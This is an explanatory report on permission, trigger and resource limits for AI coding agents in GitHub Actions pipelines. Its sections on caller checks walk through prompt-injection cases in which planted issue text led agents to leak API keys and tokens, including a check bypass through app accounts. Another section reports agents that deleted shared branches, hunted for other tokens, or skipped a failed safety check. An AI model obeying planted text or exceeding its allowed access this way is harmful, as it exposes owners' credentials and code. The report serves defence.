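# Permission, turn and resource limits on AI agents in software pipelines

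## How AI agents run in software pipelines and what can be limited

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing a program automatically every time someone changes its code. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store that includes its full history. Developers usually change the code by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss before anyone merges it. Outsiders can also submit pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Because people forget to run tests, a machine runs them on every pull request and flags the ones that fail.

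GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, has a CI service called GitHub Actions. A repository's owners write a workflow, a file that lists which jobs should run after which events. Many kinds of event can trigger a job, including a new pull request, a new issue (a bug report or a request), and a set time of day. Each job runs on a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine, and follows a list of steps. Each step either runs a command or calls an action, which is ready-made automation, often written by someone else.

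Jobs often need to write back to the repository, for instance to post a result, so GitHub creates a job token at the start of each job. The token is a credential that works only on that repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. A permissions block in the workflow file sets what the token can do. Most changes a job makes with its token do not start further workflows, which keeps a workflow from triggering itself forever. Owners can also store secrets, such as passwords, and give them to chosen jobs.

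Pipeline steps were traditionally fixed scripts. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A workflow author puts one in a pipeline by adding a step that starts the agent and gives it a prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a GitHub action for this. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a project that attacks such agents in live test repositories, reports a September 2026 search of GitHub's code that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referencing Anthropic's action, 2,200 referencing OpenAI's and 1,600 referencing Google's.

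Those counts cover files, not runs or repositories, and they miss agents that a workflow starts without a dedicated action, such as with a shell command. The share they miss is growing. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) mined the histories of about 197,000 active repositories and found that dedicated actions fell from 73.9% of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. It found agent workflows in 6,345 repositories, about 3% of the total, and in 7.9% of repositories less than a year old. Most of these agents read and comment. By the study's rough labels, 38.4% of current workflows review code, 34.4% sort issues and 5.7% write code.

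### One review, from event to comment

Anthropic's manual *Claude Code GitHub Actions* includes a complete review workflow of about twenty lines. Suppose a developer opens a pull request that changes how a site checks passwords. GitHub matches the event to the workflow's trigger, starts a runner and issues a job token that can read code, issues and pull requests but not change them. The first step copies the repository, including the proposed change, onto the runner. The second step starts the agent and gives it an API key, which it needs to call the model. Each call is billed to the key's owner.

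Before the model receives any input, the action checks the user who triggered the event. That user needs write access to the repository, and a bot is allowed only if the owners have listed it. If either check fails, the run fails.

The loop then starts, and the model receives the prompt and a description of the tools available to it. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or run a command, it writes a request to use a tool. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. Anthropic, in *How the agent loop works*, counts each round trip as one turn. In the password review, the model might spend its first turn fetching the changed lines, its second reading the code that calls them, and its third posting a comment on the line with the bug. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the loop ends, the job finishes and its token expires.

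The job token in this workflow is read-only, but the action can still post a comment because by default it authenticates as a GitHub App, a separate identity that the owners installed earlier and that has write access to code, issues and pull requests. The permissions block alone therefore does not show everything the run could change. The workflow names a single tool for posting comments, and the findings stay in the run's log unless a setting sends the review to the pull request.

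As written, the workflow covers only pull requests from branches inside the repository, because GitHub withholds secrets from fork-triggered runs on public repositories. Owners who want automatic reviews of outsiders' changes must use a different trigger, which is much riskier.

### Nobody at the keyboard

A coding agent on a laptop can stop and ask for approval before it runs a risky command, but in a pipeline it has nobody to ask. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) places this difference between levels 3 and 4 of an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. At level 3 a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps, while at level 4 a person sees only the finished result, when a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The same product can work at either level. A review comment gets even less oversight,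 because others can see it as soon as the agent posts it.

For single commands, a pipeline loses less protection than one might think by running without a human to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each got one permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact figure may not carry over to an engineer guarding a production database. Still, the results suggest that the approval prompt is not a strong safeguard.

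A person at the keyboard has a decent chance of noticing when an agent keeps repeating a failing command, but a pipeline run may have nobody watching. *DeLoop* (2026) compares runs in which an agent repeated itself with runs in which it did not. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of the looping runs failed, against 12% of the others. Hard tasks probably cause both the loops and the failures, so breaking a loop may not rescue the run, but it would at least save money. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces 68 endless-loop failures in 47 agent projects to one root cause, a repeated path with no firm bound on it. The sums can be small when someone is there to notice. In *SPOQ* (2026), a system for running several coding agents at once, one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed.

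Default settings do little to limit agents. Anthropic's agent software has no limit on turns or spending unless the developer sets one, and GitHub lets an ordinary job run for 360 minutes before it times out.

### Mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can do damage because it got something wrong, or because someone else's text told it to. The two call for different defences.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. When a safety check failed before a deployment, a third agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. None of these agents was under attack, and each was working on the user's task when it went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic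 also lists the possibility of a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, but says it did not see this in practice at the time. For setting limits, misalignment belongs with these mistakes because both originate in the agent rather than in what it reads, though a misaligned model might also look for gaps in the limits.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its owner's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model directly into saying something it should not. In prompt injection, the attacker may never interact with the agent directly, since opening an issue that the agent reads can be enough.

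Prompt injection is also hard to fix. It is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers learned to mark the form's contents as data, which the database never executes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no equivalent mark. It receives instructions and material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that the flaw may never go away completely, and that designers should rely on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

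What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can access and do. Willison warns against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. With all three, a stranger's text can make the agent fetch a secret and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this. As Isbarov and colleagues observe, agents in CI tend to have all three. They hold a job token and often other secrets, read issues and pull requests from strangers, and post public comments. Even an agent that can only comment can publish a key in a comment. A pull request can also add a file such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as its owner's instructions (configuration-file injection).

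These openings exist in real projects. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 13,392 agent workflows that confirmed 496 exploitable flaws. Some let an outsider's text steer the agent, while others let it shape the agent's answer, which a later script trusted.

Better models lower the odds of a successful attack, but the agent's access still determines how much damage a successful attack can do. Anthropic reports that its newest models, with the automatic check switched on, resisted all 720 attempts by an outside firm, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubts any such check could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions include running a second, malicious package before the tests, because an agent that followed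 them would be doing what an honest developer would do. His doubt seems justified, especially for agents whose job is to run tests.

### Four kinds of limit

A limit, for present purposes, is a rule that software outside the model enforces. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ignore hostile text does not qualify, because the model may not follow it. (Few authors write even that line. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, found explicit instructions about prompt injection in 9.4% of the workflows they labelled.)

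Limits on the start determine which events and people can start the agent. Limits on authority determine what it can read, run, change and contact. They include the token's permissions, the network rules and the tool allowlist, which lists the commands and functions the agent may use without asking a person. Limits on consumption cap turns, money, minutes and the number of runs. Limits on output apply to what the agent produces before it takes effect. For example, a workflow might accept at most three labels per run or refuse changes to certain files. GitHub's version is the staged write, in which a separate job checks the agent's proposed changes and applies them.

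Limits on an agent's authority and limits on its output overlap. An agent with no write access has to hand its changes to something else, and that handover is the natural place to limit output.

| Limit on | Agent's own mistakes | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Weak: a trusted person's request can also go wrong | Strong if it keeps strangers' text away from the agent |
| Authority | Strong: puts the worst actions out of reach | Strong: caps what a hijacked agent can do |
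| Consumption | Strong against loops, weak against a single bad action | Caps the bill an attacker can run up, but barely hinders theft |
| Output | Catches some bad changes before they take effect | Blocks forbidden changes, but not a misleading review |

Limiting who can start the agent leaves a gap, because an authorized maintainer may well run it on a stranger's pull request. Consumption limits are weak against theft because reading a secret and posting it may take only a turn or two, well within any limit that allows useful work.

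### A reviewer and a fixer

Two example jobs illustrate most of the choices. The first is a reviewer, similar to Anthropic's sample workflow. It starts when someone opens or updates a pull request, reads the change and the surrounding code, and posts comments, but never edits files. Its ordinary mistakes are missing a bug or complaining about something harmless. An attacker might get it to leak a credential or let through a change it should have flagged.

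The second is the fixer, which deals with failing tests. Khelifi and colleagues describe a working example in the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every 12 hours, one agent reviews CI failures and files issues about them. Another agent reads those issues, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests, or asks the relevant owners for help when it cannot work out a fix.

A fixer has to run code to tell whether its fix works. In a short example from Anthropic, the agent takes four turns: it runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the source file and its tests, edits the source and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass. Real failures can take many more turns. So the fixer needs a shell, permission to edit files on the runner, a way to propose its changes and a larger budget than the reviewer. Its mistakes can also reach the product if a tired maintainer merges them.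 If a fixer takes its work from issues, as the .NET one does, the owner also has to consider who else can write in them, which on a public repository is often anyone with an account.

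## Deciding who and what may start the agent

Whoever sets up an agent makes five choices about how it starts: which event triggers it, whether pull requests from forks can start it, whether the person behind the event needs write access, whether bots may start it, and whether a maintainer must approve each run. Strict choices keep strangers' text away from the agent, but a public project then loses some of the help that strangers would give it.

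### The trigger event

Triggers differ in who can set them off and in what GitHub gives the resulting job. The table below draws mainly on GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and a guide by RunsOn, a company that sells runners.

| Trigger | Who or what sets it off in a public repository | What the job can receive |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, same repository | Someone with write access | Secrets and the usual token |
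| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone, though GitHub may wait for approval | A read-only token and no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who opens a pull request | Secrets and a token that can write |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone who can open an issue or comment | Secrets and the usual token |
| `workflow_run` | The end of another workflow, possibly one that a fork started | Secrets and the usual token |
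| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone with write access, by hand | Secrets and the usual token |
| `schedule` | The clock | Secrets and the usual token |

The reviewer fits the first row. The fixer could run on a schedule or use `workflow_run` to start when the test workflow finishes. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which compiles agent jobs written in Markdown into ordinary workflow files, adds some protection to the second option. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, the compiler adds a condition that the earlier run came from the same repository, not a fork. The compiler also warns when a workflow doesn't specify which branches can trigger it.

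An agent that runs on a schedule can still read what strangers have written since its last run, even though they can't start it. Because strangers can't trigger scheduled runs, both Anthropic's action and GitHub Agentic Workflows skip their write-access checks on them. Wang and colleagues found a problem with this kind of input in a sample workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent. The workflow ran on a timer, collected issues and put their text in the prompt. A later script then applied the model's labels to the issue number in the model's output. The script checked the labels but not the number, so one stranger's issue could cause the workflow to relabel someone else's issue or pull request. Google corrected the sample after the report, but more than 100 other workflows had already adopted it or something close to it. A fixer that takes its work from public issues has the same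 weakness, however it is triggered.

### Pull requests from forks

GitHub has two pull request triggers with similar names but nearly opposite rules. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the version of the workflow file in the proposed change, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow. For pull requests from forks, GitHub therefore provides only a read-only token and withholds secrets, including the agent's API key.

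With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, which outsiders cannot change, and supplies secrets and a token with write access. This lets a job label or comment on an outsider's pull request. The trigger becomes dangerous when the workflow also fetches and runs the fork's code, usually to test it. The outsider's build script then runs with access to the owner's secrets, an attack known as a "pwn request".

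GitHub advises that a `pull_request_target` job that fetches outsiders' code should only inspect it as data and never execute it. This is not enough for an agent, because instructions planted in the code or in an added CLAUDE.md file can make reading a hostile change as bad as running it. An owner who uses `pull_request_target` to have an agent review outsiders' code should assume that any outsider can give the agent instructions while it has access to the repository's secrets.

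Attackers have exploited the `pull_request_target` trigger even without agents. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, list attacks that reached PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. In December 2024, attackers used a workflow with this trigger to publish malicious releases of the Ultralytics package. In March 2026, a compromise of Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM and Telnyx depended on, led to malicious releases of both packages. Investigators traced the Trivy compromise to the same kind of workflow. A scan reported in *github actions security in python packages* (2026) flagged dangerous triggers in 7,025 repositories of Python packages. That number is an upper bound because the scan read workflow files and could not detect protective settings kept elsewhere.

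GitHub has tightened the rules in three steps:

- Since 8 December 2025, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the workflow file always comes from the default branch. Previously a pull request aimed at an old branch could set off an old, vulnerable version of the workflow.
- In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard code-fetching action that refuses to fetch a fork's code in these workflows. An owner can override the refusal, and it does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means.
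- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set the date from which public repositories would block the trigger altogether unless their owners explicitly allow it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

Blocking the trigger does nothing about issues and comments, which still start workflows with secrets available.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is stricter about forks. According to GitHub's *Fork Support*, a workflow triggered by `pull_request` runs by default only when the change comes from a branch of the same repository. The compiled workflow compares repository ID numbers, so renaming a fork does not bypass the check. The `forks` setting can allow a named fork, all forks from one organization, or all forks. On a public repository, GitHub still withholds secrets from runs that this setting allows.

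If an open-source project blocks forks from starting the agent, the changes its maintainers know least about get no automatic review, and neither do changes from regular contributors without write access. This is a real loss for a project with few maintainers, though a maintainer can still request a review after looking at a change.

### Write access

Anthropic's write-access check applies to issue and pull request events. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting relaxes it for named users, or for everyone if the owner enters an asterisk. The setting works only if the workflow supplies its own token, so that the run does not fall back on the broad permissions of Anthropic's GitHub App. OpenAI's action has a similar check and an equivalent setting, `allow-users`. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows lets administrators, maintainers and people with write access start the agent. GitHub's *Security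 Best Practices* rates allowing all roles as high risk in a public repository.

This check causes the most trouble when a project wants the agent to deal with strangers, as in sorting new issues, because strangers write most of the issues on a popular public project. Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues used the asterisk, with a comment that the job needed it to handle issues opened by people without write access. RyotaK (2026) reproduces that sample in *Poisoning Claude Code* and explains that so many projects had the same weakness because they had copied it.

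Anthropic's security guide called the setting risky and suitable only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK, a researcher at the security firm GMO Flatt Security, thinks the setting is too risky even for labelling, because the job still holds an API key and a token that can edit or delete any issue. The action also published a publicly readable summary of each run, which an attacker could use to extract secrets. Anthropic has since turned that summary off by default, but RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against the setting. Attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at the coding tool Cline in February 2026.

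Naming a few trusted contributors seems a better compromise. They can start the agent without gaining the right to push code, which full write access would also give them. Administrators can also let someone contribute code without letting them run workflows, using the actor rules GitHub (2026) introduced in June 2026. These rules set a central policy on who may trigger workflows. Event rules, part of the same system, allow or forbid particular triggers across many repositories. Both have a trial mode that shows which runs a rule would have blocked.

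*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes an attack on a workflow that did not check who triggered it. The workflow sorted new issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and put each issue's title and text into the prompt through environment variables. This standard precaution keeps the shell from executing the text, but it does not keep a model from following instructions in it. The agent had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could write to the repository. Its permitted commands only let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues.

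The agent's permission to edit issues was enough to expose credentials. Working on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Daelman filed an issue containing planted instructions, and the agent wrote the API key and job token into the issue's text. On the public repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells scanners for this kind of flaw, but that does not undermine the demonstration.

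Google's workflow had no caller check. Wang and colleagues later found that Google's action did not originally come with one, and Google revised its security guidance after they raised the point. Daelman also tested Anthropic's action with the asterisk setting. An attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always get it to leak a privileged token, even when the agent fetched the issue with its own tools rather than receiving it in the prompt.

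### Bots

Anthropic's second check stops bots from starting the agent unless owners list them in `allowed_bots`. This prevents loops in which a bot's comment starts the agent and the agent's reply starts the bot again. The check also applies to scheduled runs, which GitHub attributes to a user, usually whoever last edited the schedule. If that was a bot, the scheduled run fails until someone adds the bot to the list.

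Blocking unlisted bots is mostly an inconvenience. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies, opens many pull requests, and the reviewer will not start on them unless the owner lists the bot. Listing it may not be enough to get a review, because according to RunsOn, Dependabot's runs also receive a read-only token and only the secrets the owner has stored separately for Dependabot. The missing reviews will matter little to most projects, since Anthropic's review skill skips pull requests that it classifies as automated or trivial.

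In January 2026 RyotaK reported a flaw that made the bot check matter for security as well. At the time, the write-access check passed any account whose name ended in the suffix that GitHub gives to apps, without looking up what the app was allowed to do. This seemed reasonable because an administrator has to install an app before it gets any special access to a repository, but an app can open an issue on a public repository without being installed there, just as any user can. A stranger could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in someone else's, and the write-access check would let it through.

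The human-actor check would have stopped the app, but it ran only when the agent was answering a mention in an issue or comment. It did not run in workflows with a fixed prompt, which start without waiting for a mention. So the attack depended on two faults: the write-access check trusted every app, and the mode meant for automation had no human-actor check.

RyotaK demonstrated the consequences on the workflow that sorted issues for Claude Code. A planted issue led the agent to read the environment variables of its process and copy them into the issue. They included the credentials that Anthropic's action uses to request its GitHub App token, which can write to code, issues and workflow files. The action's own repository had a similar workflow, which an attacker could have used to alter the action's code and reach every repository that ran the altered version.

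Anthropic fixed the bypass four days after the report by running the human-actor check in both modes. According to RyotaK, who published the details on 1 June 2026, version 1.0.94 is the first release with all the fixes, including those for the sample workflow.

### Approval before each run

An owner who wants the agent to work on strangers' material can have a maintainer approve each run. The simplest way is to have the maintainer trigger the agent, for example by mentioning it in a comment or applying a particular label. The write-access check then applies to the maintainer's account instead of the stranger's. GitHub Agentic Workflows also has a `manual-approval` setting, which pauses the workflow before the agent starts until a designated reviewer lets it continue.

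GitHub applies its own approval policies to `pull_request` runs from forks, mainly to keep strangers from using up computing time. RunsOn notes that since June 2026, when a workflow uses its job token to open or update a pull request, the resulting `pull_request` runs also wait for approval from someone with write access. So if the fixer proposes a repair with the job token, the project's tests do not run on that repair until a person approves them.

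Approval takes time, which is often what a project hoped to save by using an agent. An issue filed on Friday evening may wait until Monday for a label, and a maintainer who has to read every issue before the agent sorts it might as well sort it by hand. Approval is more practical for reviews, because glancing at a pull request takes much less time than reviewing it fully, and a maintainer can reasonably skip the agent when a change touches its instruction files. But maintainers can start approving out of habit. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command, and a busy maintainer may not read a thousand-line change more carefully than the testers read one command.

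The text can also change after a trusted person has started the run. RyotaK described an attack that combined two workflows. The first workflow's agent sorted issues from strangers, and an issue planted by the attacker made it leak a token that could edit issues. The attacker then waited for a trusted user to open an issue mentioning the agent, and edited that issue before the second workflow's agent read it. The trusted user passed the second workflow's check, but the agent read the attacker's text. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. GitHub Agentic Workflows can lock an issue while the agent works on it, but this does not work for pull requests.

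Even when nobody edits anything, a trusted user can start the agent on a thread full of strangers' comments. GitHub's tool for reading issues can limit the agent to items written by people with push access. This helps, but it also hides much of what a public project would want the agent to read.

### How many workflows lack a working check

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program to find workflows whose behavior an outsider's text can influence. It reads workflow files without running them and follows text that an outsider controls, such as an issue's title, through the prompt, the model's answer and any later steps. It then discards paths that an outsider cannot reach because of a check on the caller or an equivalent condition.

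The study uses "prompt-to-agent injection" for cases where an outsider's text reaches an agent's prompt and may steer its tools, and "prompt-to-script injection" for cases where the text shapes an answer that a later script acts on. Prompt-to-script injection can do damage even when the model has no tools. For example, GitHub's template for summarizing new issues used to paste the model's summary between quotation marks in a shell command. If the summary contained a quotation mark, the shell could treat the rest of the summary as a command. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used the old version.

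The study first looked at 1,033 ready-made actions from GitHub's marketplace and related searches, and found that only 21 let a workflow author control who could start them. Excluding the 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model, the share is still under 3%. Of the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had such controls.

The main scan covered 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text could reach a prompt or script, but a working check blocked it in 362 of those. TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, confirmed 496 as exploitable and rejected 23 as false alarms. Of the confirmed flaws, 343 were previously unknown, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed. Prompt-to-script injection appeared in 419 of the confirmed cases and prompt-to-agent injection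 in 103, with 26 counted in both.

The flaws are very unevenly spread. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives these rates:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Rate | Control over callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
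| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The built-in checks probably explain only part of this difference. GitHub's ai-inference mostly just returns an answer, which workflow authors then feed to a script, and many of them had copied the same faulty template. The scan also favors Anthropic's action, because a program that reads workflow files cannot trace an issue that the agent fetches for itself during the run. RyotaK's attack worked that way. For the same reason, the study's advice to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command deserves caution. This keeps a stranger's words out of the owner's prompt, but Daelman's tests suggest that it offers little protection if any stranger can start the run.

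The study's threat model is realistic. The attacker is an outsider or a contributor with few privileges, who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments but cannot change workflow files, settings, secrets or protected branches. The model assumes that GitHub, the runner, the model's provider and the maintainers' accounts are sound. It excludes sandbox escapes and ordinary script injection that doesn't involve an AI model.

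"Exploitable" means that the researchers judged an attack possible after reading the workflow. They did not attack all 496, and some attacks may fail in practice because of a repository's settings or because the model does not follow the attacker's instructions. The potential harm also varies. In 391 cases the attacker could influence changes on GitHub, which include adding a wrong label or comment, while 307 involved running shell commands or other tools. The scan also misses some flaws. Of 400 alerts the researchers checked that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, 13 were real. Only 26 maintainers responded to the reports, and they accepted or fixed 24 cases.

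Attackers could exploit 429 of the 496 flaws through issues and 50 through pull request titles and descriptions, so GitHub's new block on `pull_request_target` will leave most of the flaws open. Caller checks can close them, but workflow authors seldom add their own. Of the 881 workflows where an outsider's text could get through, 335 had a working check built into the action and only 56 had one that the author had added.

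## Giving the agent read access and applying its changes in a separate job

Caller checks are missing or faulty often enough that an owner should plan for a run in which a stranger steers the agent. The credentials the agent can reach determine what the stranger can change in the repository. The safest arrangement gives the agent a read-only token. To make a change, the agent records a request, and a second job with its own token applies or rejects it.

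### What the job token can do

A workflow author sets the job token's permissions with the `permissions` key, which GitHub (2021) added so authors could give each workflow only the access it needs. The key can go at the top of the workflow file, where it covers every job, or inside a single job. Each line under it names one kind of access, called a scope, and sets it to `read`, `write` or `none`. If the author lists any scope, GitHub sets every unlisted scope to `none`.

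Without the key, the token gets the default permissions that administrators chose for the repository, the organization or the whole enterprise. *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, part of GitHub's reference documentation, lists two defaults. The permissive default lets the token write to code, issues, pull requests, packages and most other things. The restricted default lets it read code and packages but gives it no access to issues or pull requests. Someone auditing a workflow file that lacks the key therefore also has to look up the setting.

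Four scopes matter most for the reviewer and the fixer:

- `contents` covers the code. With read access, a job can copy the repository and its history. Write access, as Kaschimer (2026), in *The GitHub Actions `permissions` Block*, explains, lets it create commits and branches. The scope has no setting for individual branches, so keeping the token off the main branch takes a separate branch protection rule.
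- `issues` covers bug reports and their comments. Write access includes editing text that other people wrote.
- `pull-requests` works similarly. A job that can comment on a pull request can also retitle it or close it, and can approve it if the owners let GitHub Actions do so. No scope covers commenting alone.
- `workflows` controls changes to the workflow files themselves. The job token can never have this permission, even with write access to the rest of the code. Only other credentials, such as a GitHub App's token, can carry it.

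Many agent workflows also include `id-token: write`, which lets the job request a short-lived token that proves its identity to an outside service, such as a cloud provider. Despite its name, GitHub explains, this permission does not let the job modify the repository. What the job can do with the outside service depends on the access that service grants.

Two GitHub settings outside the workflow file can change the token's access. An administrator can give fork-triggered runs a write token instead of the usual read-only one, and organization and enterprise owners can stop repositories from granting the token write access.

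### The smallest sets for the reviewer and the fixer

The table gives the permissions each example needs, first if the agent makes its own changes and then if a second job makes them.

| | Agent makes its own changes | Agent's job, when split | Writing job, when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: write` | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: read` | `pull-requests: write` |
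| Fixer | `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write`, `actions: read` | `contents: read`, `actions: read` | `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` |

The fixer needs `actions: read` to see the results of the failed tests. If it takes its work from issues, its job also needs `issues: read`.

Splitting the job reduces risk more for the fixer than for the reviewer. A fixer that applies its own changes can push to any unprotected branch for as long as it runs, including while it executes a test suite that a stranger may have influenced. With the split, only a job that starts after the agent has finished can push. Without the split, a hijacked reviewer with `pull-requests: write` could close other people's pull requests or rewrite their descriptions.

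### When the agent holds another token

Anthropic's sample review workflow posts its comments as the Claude GitHub App, not with the read-only job token. The line `id-token: write` makes this possible. If the workflow does not supply a `github_token`, Anthropic's action uses its identity token to authenticate as the app, and the app's permissions apply instead of those in the workflow file. If the workflow supplies the job token, the `permissions` key limits what the action can do on GitHub.

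Installing the app grants it read and write access to code, issues, pull requests, discussions, checks, Actions runs, workflow files and repository hooks (which notify outside addresses of events in the repository). The app can also read administration settings, members, merge queues, metadata and statuses. Anthropic's action uses only the permissions for code, issues and pull requests. The rest are for other Claude products that share the app, and GitHub does not let the installer accept only some of the permissions.

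The list can also grow. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Security* guide for the action listed read access to Actions and checks and did not list repository hooks. The list now includes write access to Actions and checks, as well as access to repository hooks. GitHub asks the account's owner to approve each addition and keeps the old permissions until then, so an audit should check which permissions the owner has approved.

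The app's token is short-lived and works only on the repository where the action is running. But RyotaK's work on Anthropic's action showed that the token could write to workflow files in that repository, which the job token cannot do. The sample reviewer's tool list, which names a single tool for posting comments, and the isolation of its credentials therefore provide protection that a reader of the file might attribute to the read-only permissions.

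Owners have three alternatives to the official app. The simplest is to pass the job token, which has only the declared permissions. According to *Security*, owners should always do this if they let people without write access start the agent. It is the best choice for the reviewer in any case.

An owner can also create a custom GitHub App. According to Anthropic's *Setup Guide*, the app's token has only the permissions the owner configures, but the action requires write access to code, issues and pull requests. This setup removes access to workflow files and repository hooks, but still grants more access than a reviewer needs.

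The last option is a personal access token, which a person creates and stores as a secret. GitHub suggests it as an alternative to an app when the job token lacks a permission. It is a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' text. *Security* warns that the token stays the same between runs, so an attacker could recover it piece by piece through repeated prompt injection.

When the fixer uses the job token, the project's tests wait for approval before they run on a repair. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for missing tests is to replace the job token with an app's token. An owner who follows this advice just to get the tests running may give the agent far more access than before. Giving the app's token to the writing job instead lets the tests run without increasing the agent's access.

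### How GitHub Agentic Workflows splits the work

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened as a public preview in June, builds this split into the workflows it compiles. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages. For the fixer, they work as follows:

1. GitHub starts the agent's job with a token that can only read. In strict mode, the compiler rejects a workflow that gives this job write permissions.
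2. The agent reads the failed test's output, edits files and reruns the tests. Its edits and commits exist only on the runner.
3. To propose the repair, the agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request`. The tool checks the request's format and adds it to a file. The agent receives an ID confirming that the tool recorded the request, but nothing has happened on GitHub yet.
4. The agent exits. The job turns its commits into a patch, a file listing the lines it added and removed, and uploads this with the list of requests.
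5. A detection job downloads both and asks a model to look for signs of an attack. This job has no write access either.
6. The writing job starts with its own token. It checks the request against the owner's rules, cleans the text, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a draft pull request.

The jobs pass data as files through GitHub's artifact storage. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) forbids sending requests through environment variables, network connections or shared disks because artifact storage keeps a record and controls access. It also forbids giving the agent any access to the writing job's credentials, so even an attacker with full control of the agent can only leave requests for that job.

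Other developers may change the main branch while the agent works. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the writing job first tries to merge the patch with the latest code. If the two conflict, it applies the patch to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. A failed push cancels the run's remaining writes but does not undo those that have already succeeded, so only some of the run's changes may be applied.

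An owner who uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's action can build a similar split by hand, with a read-only agent job followed by a script that applies its output. The script then becomes the weak point, as it was in most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed. One such flaw is a write aimed at the wrong item. GitHub Agentic Workflows guards against this on pull requests by limiting writes such as review comments and closures, by default, to the pull request that triggered the run. An owner can instead allow writes to any pull request. A fixer that runs on a timer may need this setting to update its earlier repairs, since no pull request triggered it. The owner can then require a title prefix or label so that the fixer can push only to pull requests marked as its own.

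### The rules an owner can set

The owner declares which types of write the agent may request and how many of each. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents dozens of types, from adding a label to updating a release. By default, a run can open one issue and one pull request, post one comment plus ten on lines of code, and make five requests to add labels. If a planted instruction tells the agent to open 500 issues, the writing job will open at most one. But these limits apply to each run, so an attacker who can start the agent repeatedly can get more writes through.

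If the workflow declares no write types, the compiler allows the agent to create one issue by default. An owner who wants the agent to write nothing has to set `create-issue: false`.

Reviews need a separate rule because they can approve or block a pull request. GitHub recommends setting `allowed-events` to permit only comments. A hijacked review agent can then still praise a malicious change, but its review won't count as an approval.

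For the fixer, the important rules concern files. By default, the writing job refuses any patch that touches these:

- lists of the packages a project depends on, such as `package.json`
- instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`
- the `.github` folder, which holds the workflows, and other top-level folders whose names start with a dot
- common documents such as `README.md`, which agents often load as context

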